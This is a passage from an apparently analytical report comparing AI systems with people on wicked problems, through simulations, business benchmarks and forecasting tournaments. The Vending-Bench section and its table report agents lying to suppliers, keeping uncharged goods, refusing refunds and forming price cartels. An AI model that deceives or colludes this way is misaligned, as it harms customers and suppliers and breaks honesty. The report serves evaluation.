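The judges' independence matters more. Suppose two judges know nothing about housing. In 40% of cases one plan is much longer, and both judges choose it. In the other cases each tosses a coin. They will agree 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), as before. If length is unrelated to quality, each judge picks the better plan only half the time, and adding a hundred judges like them would not make the verdict more accurate.

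Markers can also agree often because almost nothing passes. On the Remote Labor Index, markers agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded, but almost every agent had failed. Two markers who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. When the Index's markers judged whether one of two AI products was better or the two were equal, they agreed in 56.9% of cases, compared with 33% by chance, and seldom chose opposite winners.

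All these calculations assume that one plan is truly better. Suppose instead that one plan gives the city's 400 flats to families and the other gives them to the people who have lived outside longest. Every judge understands both plans perfectly, and 82% of them care more about families. Two judges picked at random will again agree about 70% of the time, because the equation is the same. But q is now the share of the panel with a particular view rather than a judge's accuracy, and the 18% who chose the other plan made no mistake.

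The win rate then measures the opinions of whoever sat on the panel. If the council replaced a random half of the judges with people who would prioritize those who have been homeless longest, the families' plan would lose, with support falling to about 41%. Adding judges of the same kind would measure the panel's views more precisely but wouldn't show which view was right.

Researchers could partly separate the two cases by showing judges the same pair of plans again a few months later. Judges who had made careless errors would change their answers more often than judges with settled values. The council could also ask judges for their reasons. Somebody can check whether a plan forgets the cost of heating, but the council has to weigh a position such as "families should come first" against others.

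### Plans for a real city

No published benchmark appears to give AI systems and experienced practitioners the same policy problem and have judges compare the plans without knowing who wrote them. GDPval includes government work, and the strongest models in 2025 came close to matching experts there. But one of its government tasks is to answer an email about a retirement savings plan. An AI that does this well could save a housing department time, but the email's question has a known answer, which the employee only needs to find and explain.

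Even so, the benchmark results make it more likely that judges will prefer AI's work to people's. AI has matched or beaten individual experts on most of GDPval's self-contained tasks, and its success rate on freelance projects rose quickly during 2026. AI could probably write a housing plan that many service managers would prefer to one by a single planner with the same file. It is less clear whether they would prefer it to a plan by a whole department that knew the local landlords and used AI itself.

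None of these benchmarks measures outcomes, because the marking ends before anybody acts on the work. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that markers would have to wait to evaluate, such as raising a website's position in search results. That exclusion makes sense for a benchmark, but it would rule out every programme to reduce homelessness, because judges of a housing plan can only guess how many people will be sleeping outside a few years later.

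Researchers could measure how accurate those guesses are by taking pairs of past programmes with known results, removing the names and dates, and asking managers which worked better. Suppose the managers were right 60% of the time and preferred the AI's plan in 82% of cities. If their guesses were equally accurate whoever wrote the plan, the AI's plan would work better in about 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.4, or 56%, of cities. If the AI's polish had influenced the managers, the figure would be lower.

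## Simulated towns, businesses and crises

A simulation lets researchers test a plan without waiting years or putting real people at risk. They build a computer model of a town or a business, let a person or an AI system make decisions in it, and watch what changes. The model can include side effects, delays and conditions that shift while the player is deciding, which judges have to imagine when they read a housing plan. Researchers can also give a hundred players the same starting position, which is impossible in a real city. For these reasons, psychologists have spent four decades simulating the jobs of mayors, fire chiefs and power plant operators, as *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* describes.

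### The mayor of Lohhausen

The best-known of these simulations is Lohhausen, a small invented town created by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues. Students played the mayor for ten simulated years, over about ten hours. According to Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure*, they could run the town's watch factory, set taxes and build housing, among other things. The model had more than 2,000 variables. Dörner and Funke (2017) explain in *Complex Problem Solving* that the variables in such problems affect each other, change over time and are partly hidden from the player, and that the goals can conflict. For example, a mayor who built homes might please the residents but leave too little money for the factory.

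People who fail at these tasks typically react to the latest feedback, gather only some of the information they need, and jump between topics without finishing any. Under pressure they also reflect less, take more risks and stop testing their ideas. A player who deals with each complaint separately may fix a symptom while making its cause worse, for instance by taxing employers to pay for shelters until an employer leaves.

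Reacting to the latest feedback is especially harmful when results come late. Suppose 300 people sleep outside and a shelter takes two years to open. A council that looks only at how many people are sleeping outside orders 300 beds this year and, because the number hasn't changed, another 300 next year. The first 300 beds house everyone, so the 300 that open a year later aren't needed.

Dörner's team reported that IQ did not predict which mayors did well. Staying calm did, and so did switching easily between analysing details and considering the town as a whole. If intelligence really made no difference in Lohhausen, that would support the sceptics who say it isn't what limits people at wicked problems. However, *The Impact of Symmetry* reports that later researchers blamed the low correlations in early simulations on design flaws and unreliable scores. Unreliable scores hide a real relationship:

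observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the IQ test × reliability of the simulation score)

If the true correlation between IQ and performance in a simulation were 0.6, but the IQ test had a reliability of 0.9 and the simulation had a reliability of only 0.25, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.28. In better-built simulations, performance correlated moderately to strongly with other mental abilities.

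But many of the newer simulations are much simpler. Dörner and Funke complain that the international school study PISA tested problem solving in 2012 with ticket machines and MP3 players. In *When Less Is Less*, researchers who had helped develop both small and large simulations also doubt that a set of simple systems can measure an ability as broad as complex problem solving. The correlation with intelligence may therefore have risen partly because the tests became more like intelligence tests. The later results are only slightly better evidence against the sceptics than the weak evidence Lohhausen provides for them.

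Studies that put a language model in charge of one of these towns are hard to find. The closest may be *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), which tested five models on uncertainty, risk and adapting when the rules change. It found that the models made nearly the best possible decisions but learned differently from people. The study tested these skills separately because realistic tasks combine them. A mayor of Lohhausen needs them all at once, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would run the town.

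### A year with a vending machine

AI researchers have mostly built simulated businesses instead. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of the testing company Andon Labs, introduced one of the first in *Vending-Bench* (2025). In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine on a San Francisco street. It is told to have as much money as possible in the bank after one simulated year.

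The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them, and its inbox refreshes overnight. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing a deal, and even trusted ones can go out of business. Goods arrive at a storeroom, sometimes late. The agent then stocks the machine, sets prices, collects the cash and deals with customers who demand refunds. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The agent is scored only on its final bank balance, so unsold stock is worth nothing.

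This tests how well the agent plans around delays. If the machine sells 20 cans a day and deliveries take five days, the agent has to reorder when it still has 100 cans. If the delivery is then three days late, the agent loses 60 sales, but keeping more cans in reserve ties up money it may need for something else. The agent has to keep track of stock, deliveries and money over 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

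The models of early 2025 often lost track of what had happened. An agent might act as if an order had arrived when it had not, then repeat useless actions or give up. Backlund and Petersson found that this usually happened well after the model's memory was full, so a full memory did not directly explain it. By September 2026, the best agents worked steadily through the simulated year and found good prices. The table shows their average balances when working alone. It also summarizes what Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports about their conduct, including in games against other agents.

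| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

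Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Such a lie can raise the bank balance, and the score has no penalty for it. Astra earned the most without lying, so lying wasn't necessary to do well. A council would still have to check how an agent had persuaded landlords to accept its tenants, since a good street count wouldn't reveal it. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a larger vending simulation, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

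The comparison with people relies on an estimate. Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* treats that figure as skilled human performance. But a person may find it hard to discover such a strategy and follow it through thousands of messages, especially without knowing how the simulation works. A fair comparison would require experienced shopkeepers to play the year themselves, with and without an AI assistant.

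Replaying a situation also has limits here. As *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out, a language model writes the suppliers' replies, so two agents that start identically can receive different offers. Fixed rules would avoid this, but several simulations that use them leave out negotiation with suppliers.

### From the simulation to real shops

Andon Labs has also had agents run real businesses, which helps show what its simulation leaves out. In an early deployment, a Claude model running a vending machine in Anthropic's offices lost money at first, and staff talked the model into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs drew on such deployments to add difficult suppliers and refund demands to the simulation.

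A later agent, Luna, manages a shop in San Francisco with human employees. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Four months' rent would account for $30,000 of that, and many new shops lose money at first. Luna's management of people is more revealing, because it approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. The vending simulation has no employees, so it could not have exposed this weakness.

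In a trial that began on 30 November 2026, three newer models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all 15 lost money. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business. No people ran matching businesses for comparison, and few people would make a profit in 77 hours. The agents also had to find a product and customers, whereas in the simulation customers come to the vending machine. The trial therefore doesn't prove the simulation wrong, but a high balance in the simulation is clearly not enough to predict success in a new business.

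### Rivals and crises

Other simulations test how agents deal with each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Even if all the agents had kept the deal, it would not count as agreement in this report's sense, because the customers who would have paid the higher prices had no say. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, with no human players.

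An older test compared AI with people at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. In 2022, Meta reported that its system Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, had scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. Its opponents were hobby players rather than diplomats, and Diplomacy has a fixed rule for winning. The result is good evidence that AI can bargain towards a goal it has been given.

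Crisis simulations are closer to politics. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had five models run eight imaginary nations through three scenarios, ten times each. All five escalated the conflict at first, and none significantly calmed it over the course of the simulation. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. The models are also now far out of date.

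In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 214 national security experts played out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams of players in separate runs. The models' choices did not change significantly with the simulated players' personalities, even with descriptions such as "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath". Such a comparison can show where models and experts differ, but not who handled the crisis better, because nobody knows how the real governments would have responded to each move.

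### What the designer decides

A simulated city could test some of the abilities the council needs. An AI would avoid common human mistakes if it accounted for shelter beds already on order and detected when a rent subsidy was raising rents elsewhere. The claim about foresight would gain support if the AI did this more reliably than human planners using AI, across many simulated cities with different rules.

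But the test could not settle what the city's goals should be. Vending-Bench counts only money, and the agent is told this at the start. A designer could follow Lohhausen and include several goals, such as jobs, housing and a balanced budget, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each, as anyone writing a rubric does.

The designer also decides how the simulated city works. If the designer assumes that a flat keeps four in five tenants off the street, an AI will find that flats are effective. The council would learn only what the designer already believed, unless the figure came from evidence such as the results of a housing lottery.

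A powerful planner can make a simulation's errors more harmful. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 plans in the simulation, each of which would actually reduce the street count by 10%. If the simulation's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best-looking plan will appear to reduce the count by about 26%. The AI will have picked the plan whose effect the simulation overestimates most, and trying more plans would widen the gap between the predicted and actual reductions. The council can guard against this by testing the chosen plan in a second simulation built by other people, provided the two don't have the same errors.

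### Simulated citizens

A model of homelessness also has to include people who respond to the policy, and language models can be used to simulate them. A researcher describes a shop owner or a tenant to the language model and asks how that person would react to a plan. The council can build a shelter only once, so hearing thousands of simulated objections first would be useful. An objection that no planner had thought of would be useful even if the simulation was wrong about how many residents shared it.

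Some evidence suggests that the method can work for individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted each person's answers to a long-running social survey. Its predictions matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for instance, the model would have matched 68%.

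Predicting answers to a familiar survey is easier than predicting how a shop owner will respond when a shelter opens next door. He may change his mind after meeting the people who live there, or organise his neighbours against it. The crisis study is another reason to doubt such predictions, because a simulation in which pacifists and sociopaths act alike would also miss conflicts between residents.

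Suppose 90% of shop owners, 40% of nurses and 20% of tenants support a plan. If the groups are equally large, overall support is 50%. A simulation that gave every group 50% support would get the total right but would not show that four in five tenants were opposed. An AI mediator practising on these simulated residents would find agreement much easier to reach than it would with the real ones.

The danger is greater if the same model writes the plan and simulates the citizens, because any error about tenants will appear in both. Researchers could check for this by asking real residents the same questions and comparing the answers group by group. Even very accurate simulations could only be used to predict whether tenants would accept the plan, not to accept it on their behalf.

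## Forecasting tournaments

Prediction is the part of a wicked problem on which people and AI can compete most fairly. A city can check a forecast of next winter's street count against the result, even though it may argue for years about its housing programme. Somebody first has to write the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. For a street count, these might specify whether to include people asleep in cars. After that, the score doesn't depend on whether a judge likes the answer, so polish and length don't help. People and AI can also forecast on the same day, before anyone knows the result, so the AI cannot have seen it in training.

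In 2026, AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions of this kind. No tournament has shown that they are clearly better, and nearly all the evidence is about events a few months away.

### Keeping score

A forecaster's Brier score, on which lower is better, depends on skill in the long run and mostly on luck in the short run. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, the perfect forecaster's average of 0.21 was only 0.01 better than that of one who says 60%. But when the event happens, the perfect forecaster is ahead by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16), and when it doesn't, the other is ahead by 0.13 (0.36 against 0.49). These swings are much bigger than the average gap of 0.01, and their variance is 0.0084. A standard formula gives the number of questions needed to detect the gap:

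questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ (average gap)² = 7.84 × 0.0084 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 660

In a two-sided test, the 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The questions must also be independent, because ten questions about the same election may provide little more information than one. In a tournament of 50 independent questions, the forecaster who always says 60% would beat the perfect forecaster about 22% of the time.

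Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares AI with people using a head-to-head score based on logarithms. For a yes-or-no question:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(probability the AI gave to what happened ÷ probability the people gave to it)

A score of zero means the AI and the people did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better. If the AI says 60% and the people say 70%, the AI scores about −15 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't. When 70% is the true chance, the AI loses about 2.2 points a question on average, which is a useful comparison for the results below.

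### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose founders include academics who study prediction. Half its questions are about data series, such as whether a share price or an interest rate will have risen by a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are often about one-off events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (16 July 2026) reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI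 to rank above the superforecasters. Seventeen AI entries also ranked above them in early results on the data questions, where looking up past figures gives AI an advantage.

These results came sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute had expected. Its paper *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress, and projected that LLMs would match them in November 2026.

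An earlier paper, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), also reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, but its evidence was weaker. As Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out, that comparison used questions whose answers were already known, and some of the articles the system found contained information from after the forecast date. The leak affected only about 1.65% of search results, but the system's lead was also small, at 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. The entries on the ForecastBench leaderboard, by contrast, forecast events that had not happened yet.

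The weak point of the July comparison is the human side. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis without peer review, 39 superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, on 21 July 2024. The latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions it does so by subtracting the market's own error:

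adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters averaged 0.083 and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score, on different questions, is −0.022. The comparison is fair only if beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2026 as in 2024. The institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

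Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Discussion and updating are central to how they normally work, and in experiments teams have beaten individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Using the superforecasters' median, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast, only partly makes up for the lack of discussion and updating.

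Forecasters also receive the market's price with each market question. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and sells for 36 cents amounts to a forecast of about 36%. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, but neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, ForecastBench's own basic models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71.

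The city's street count has no market price, so a model that relies on market prices would be much less useful to the council than its rank suggests. The human forecasters also had market prices, and nobody has measured how much less accurate they would be without them.

### The Metaculus Cup and FutureEval

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner, which beat systems from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

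This was a striking improvement on the summer 2025 Cup, in which a simple AI entrant run by Metaculus came 37th out of 551. But anyone can enter the Cup, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although de Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring Cup.

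FutureEval, also run by Metaculus, has stronger human forecasters. Each season, ten professionals hand-picked by Metaculus answer some of the same questions as the AI entrants, or bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into a team, mostly by taking the median of their forecasts, and does the same for the professionals. In the spring 2026 season, it compared the teams on 99 shared questions and chose the bot team by the bots' results on the other questions, so that lucky answers to the 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team.

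The summer results, published on 1 December 2026, were almost even. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
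| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.0, calculated from the p-value |

Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the bots clearly closed most of the gap. It is unknown whether they have improved since then, because the change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance. A near-zero score also doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because the summer interval includes a six-point lead for either side. For comparison, a forecaster who always says 60% when the chance is 70% loses only 2.2 points.

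Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Pooling the bots' forecasts improves their accuracy because their mistakes partly cancel out. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots removes the benefit, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1.

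Metaculus found that the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A council that cares most about avoiding a bad surprise might therefore prefer the bots, even though the professionals were usually a little closer.

### Why the results differ

In one sense, AI won the Cup, tied with people on ForecastBench and narrowly lost to them in FutureEval within five months. Differences in the rules explain much of the variation in these results.

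| | ForecastBench | Summer Metaculus Cup | FutureEval, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 superforecasters, who answered once in 2024 | Anyone who enters | Ten hand-picked professionals |
| AI | Each system on its own, though it may combine several models | Each bot on its own | The ten best bots, combined |
| Questions | Half from data series, half from markets, with the price given | Public events over about four months | Events within the season, on questions that Metaculus wrote |
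| Basis of comparison | Different questions, adjusted for difficulty | Same questions, with points for being close for longer | Same questions, with one forecast scored |
| Result | Statistical tie | AI first, second and fifth | Statistical tie, with four professionals above every bot |

The Cup rewards entrants who keep their forecasts up to date. A bot can reread the news every night, whereas an amateur with a job may neglect a question for weeks. FutureEval scores the forecast at a single moment, which removes most of that advantage. Luck also has a lot to do with who takes the top few places in the Cup, because it has so many entrants.

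In the spring FutureEval season, the bots were ahead of the professionals on numerical questions but behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. With only 21 numerical questions, this is weak evidence, but the pattern fits AI's good results on ForecastBench's data series.

Some AI forecasters have also made money. A developer behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. We hear about him because he won, so his return is less remarkable than the same return would be from a trader chosen in advance.

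### Scoring a prediction about prediction

FutureEval comes closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. The prediction has held so far, since the bot team has never beaten the professionals. But the professionals led by about 20 points in the season when Narayanan and Kapoor made the prediction, and that lead has since disappeared.

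Narayanan and Kapoor think the professionals are already close to the irreducible error. If so, the bots' score against them should level off around zero, however much the underlying models improve. Otherwise, the bots should overtake the professionals, perhaps soon. The next few seasons will therefore be more informative than the last two.

To refute the prediction, a team of bots would have to beat a team of professionals on political questions in more than one season. A lead of 2.2 points a question seems a reasonable minimum. If scores vary as much as they did in the spring, detecting that lead would take about 550 shared questions, or between five and six seasons of 99 questions each. Metaculus could reach that number sooner by giving the professionals more questions each season. Another Cup victory wouldn't refute the prediction, because it wouldn't show how trained teams would have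 done.

Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed the human teams simple automated tools, and tournament professionals now use language models. Metaculus's overview cites a study of 991 people whose forecasts became 24–28% more accurate with help from an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. If professionals who use AI only tie with bots working alone, their own judgement may be adding little on questions like these. Or they may be using ordinary chatbots, which forecast worse than the specialised bots, and improving on them a good deal. Metaculus could test this by giving half the professionals the best bot's forecasts and letting them make any changes they liked.

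### From "what will happen" to "what if we did this?"

The council also needs to know how the street count would differ if it built shelters instead of subsidising rents, and tournaments mostly leave out such questions.

Conditional questions, such as whether the homeless count will rise if the council builds shelters, are closer to wicked problems than ordinary forecasting questions are. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Their new benchmark for conditional questions was months away.

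Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead the council. In this invented example, half of all years are hard, with rising rents, and the council is much more likely to build shelters in those years:

| | Years in which the council builds | Chance of a rise with shelters | Chance of a rise without shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard years | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Mild years | 20% | 10% | 30% |

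Shelters cut the chance of a rise in homelessness by 20 percentage points in both kinds of year. But the council builds mostly in hard years, so the overall chance of a rise is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% when it builds and 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38% when it doesn't. An accurate conditional forecaster would report 42% and 38%, and the council might conclude that shelters make homelessness worse.

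Separate forecasts for hard and mild years would solve this problem. Ten such yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to forecast but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works. The method also fails if nobody thinks of the condition that matters. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what changes. This lets them check forecasts against the decision's actual effect, which they can't do in a real city, although a game is easier to forecast.

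AI forecasts can be faster and cheaper than people's, which is an advantage even where they are no more accurate. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, got an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch in five minutes for $8. At those prices, forecasts for 50 versions of the housing programme would cost $400 instead of $500,000. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who need to explore alternatives and understand what would make each outcome more likely. Cheap forecasts would help with that, but only if the council can trust the AI's answers to "what if" questions.

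### Predicting lives and experiments

An older contest shows how little even good data can reveal about a particular household. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, run in 2017. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for thousands of American families when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to the age of nine.

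The organisers withheld some families' results and used them to measure how much each team's predictions improved on predicting the average for every family. On this scale, 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes, including eviction. If 6% of families face eviction, predicting 6% for every family gives a Brier score of 0.056, and an entry that reaches 0.05 on the organisers' scale lowers that only to about 0.054. The best machine-learning entries did little better than a simple formula with four inputs.

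Part of the reason is that the surveys missed important events and relationships, which researchers found in later interviews with 40 of the families. The contest shows that more data and more elaborate methods can fail to help much. It doesn't establish a limit for AI today, because it came before modern language models, which could read both a caseworker's notes and a table of survey answers. The council could still predict the total number of evictions quite well without knowing which tenants would lose their flats, because many individual errors cancel out in a total.

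Experiments are better suited to testing "what if" forecasts, because researchers have already measured the intervention's effect. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with more than 100,000 participants. In a typical survey experiment, only some participants read a message, and then everyone answers the same questions. The researchers asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers and calculated the predicted effects from them.

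The model's predictions were at least as accurate as the human forecasters', with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. Memorization can't explain the result, because the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that were not in the training data. This is the best evidence here that AI can predict what an intervention would do, and it comes from a model that is now very old.

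Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three messages change people's support for a shelter by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is twice the real effect. GPT-4 tended to overestimate effects. Its predictions would still help the council choose the best of the three messages, but a council deciding whether flats are worth their cost needs to know how many people the flats would keep off the street.

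The outcomes were also survey answers, usually given a few minutes after the message. Getting a flat changes someone's life for years, and neighbours and landlords also respond to the programme. Forecasting the results of housing lotteries like the city's would be a much harder test, especially if caseworkers using the models also competed.

### Years instead of months

A new shelter will stand for decades, but tournaments test forecasts over weeks or months. The Cup lasts about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are skewed towards the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

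A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days in advance as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance. Such skill could help a city plan for next winter, but a housing programme may take ten years. Chance events also accumulate over time, so AI may have little room to beat people at forecasting rents in 2036.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks such as climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. These results cover only people, but if they also hold for housing, an AI that matches superforecasters might match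 housing experts too. The tournament's forecasts about later decades remain unchecked.

Researchers can't easily avoid the wait for outcomes by asking a current model to "predict" past events, because its training data usually includes what happened next. The overview from Metaculus cites evidence that models can't ignore such knowledge when told to. A model trained only on text from before a certain year would be a better test subject.

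Forecasters can compare their answers while they wait for the outcome. Alexander asked FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch estimated 7%, a second AI system 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5–10%. The agreement suggests that none of them made an obvious mistake, but all three may share the same blind spot, and nobody will know who was right until 2040.

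A council could make an AI's ten-year forecast easier to check by also asking it how many flats will be occupied after one year and how many tenants will have fallen behind with the rent after two. If the AI gets these badly wrong, the council can stop relying on its later forecasts before spending most of the money. Early success is weaker evidence, because the AI could be right about the flats and still fail to foresee a recession in year six.

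## Experiments on proposing solutions and reaching agreement

Somebody has to propose a housing programme before anyone can forecast its effects, and residents have to live with it once it exists. Researchers have tested AI both on proposing solutions and on helping people reach agreement. AI's proposals have mostly scored as well as people's or better. The evidence on agreement is more limited, and the largest recent experiments study persuasion rather than agreement.

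### A crowd and a classroom

In 2023, an open contest asked for business ideas for the circular economy, in which firms reuse materials instead of throwing them away. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues) compared ideas from people around the world with ideas from GPT-4. Three hundred evaluators each rated 13 ideas, picked at random from a pool of 234. They gave GPT-4's ideas higher marks for environmental and financial value, and people's ideas higher marks for novelty. People were also more likely to produce the rare, highly novel ideas. Nobody started the businesses, so the marks for value reflect only the evaluators' impressions.

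A council that can fund only one programme should care more about the best idea than the average one. As an invented example, suppose people's ideas are worth 50 points on average with a standard deviation of 15, and AI's are worth 55 with a standard deviation of 8. If both are normally distributed, a random AI idea is likely to be better than a random human one, but the best of 100 human ideas will be worth about 88 and the best of 100 AI ideas about 75. The human advantage would disappear if nobody on the council could recognise the best idea.

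GPT-4's ideas were similar partly because of how the researchers prompted it. When they instructed it to make each new idea different from the previous ones, its ideas became more novel without losing value.

Byrge, Guzik and Gilde, in *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process*, entered GPT-4o in an international student contest built around a "fuzzy situation", which they describe as an example of a wicked problem. The theme was how AI will change the way people work, live, play and learn. GPT-4o wrote three entries, which competed with 68 from teams in grades 7–9. Trained evaluators, who did not know that any entries came from AI, gave the AI entries an average of 50.8 points out of 60 and the students' entries 29.4. One AI entry came first overall.

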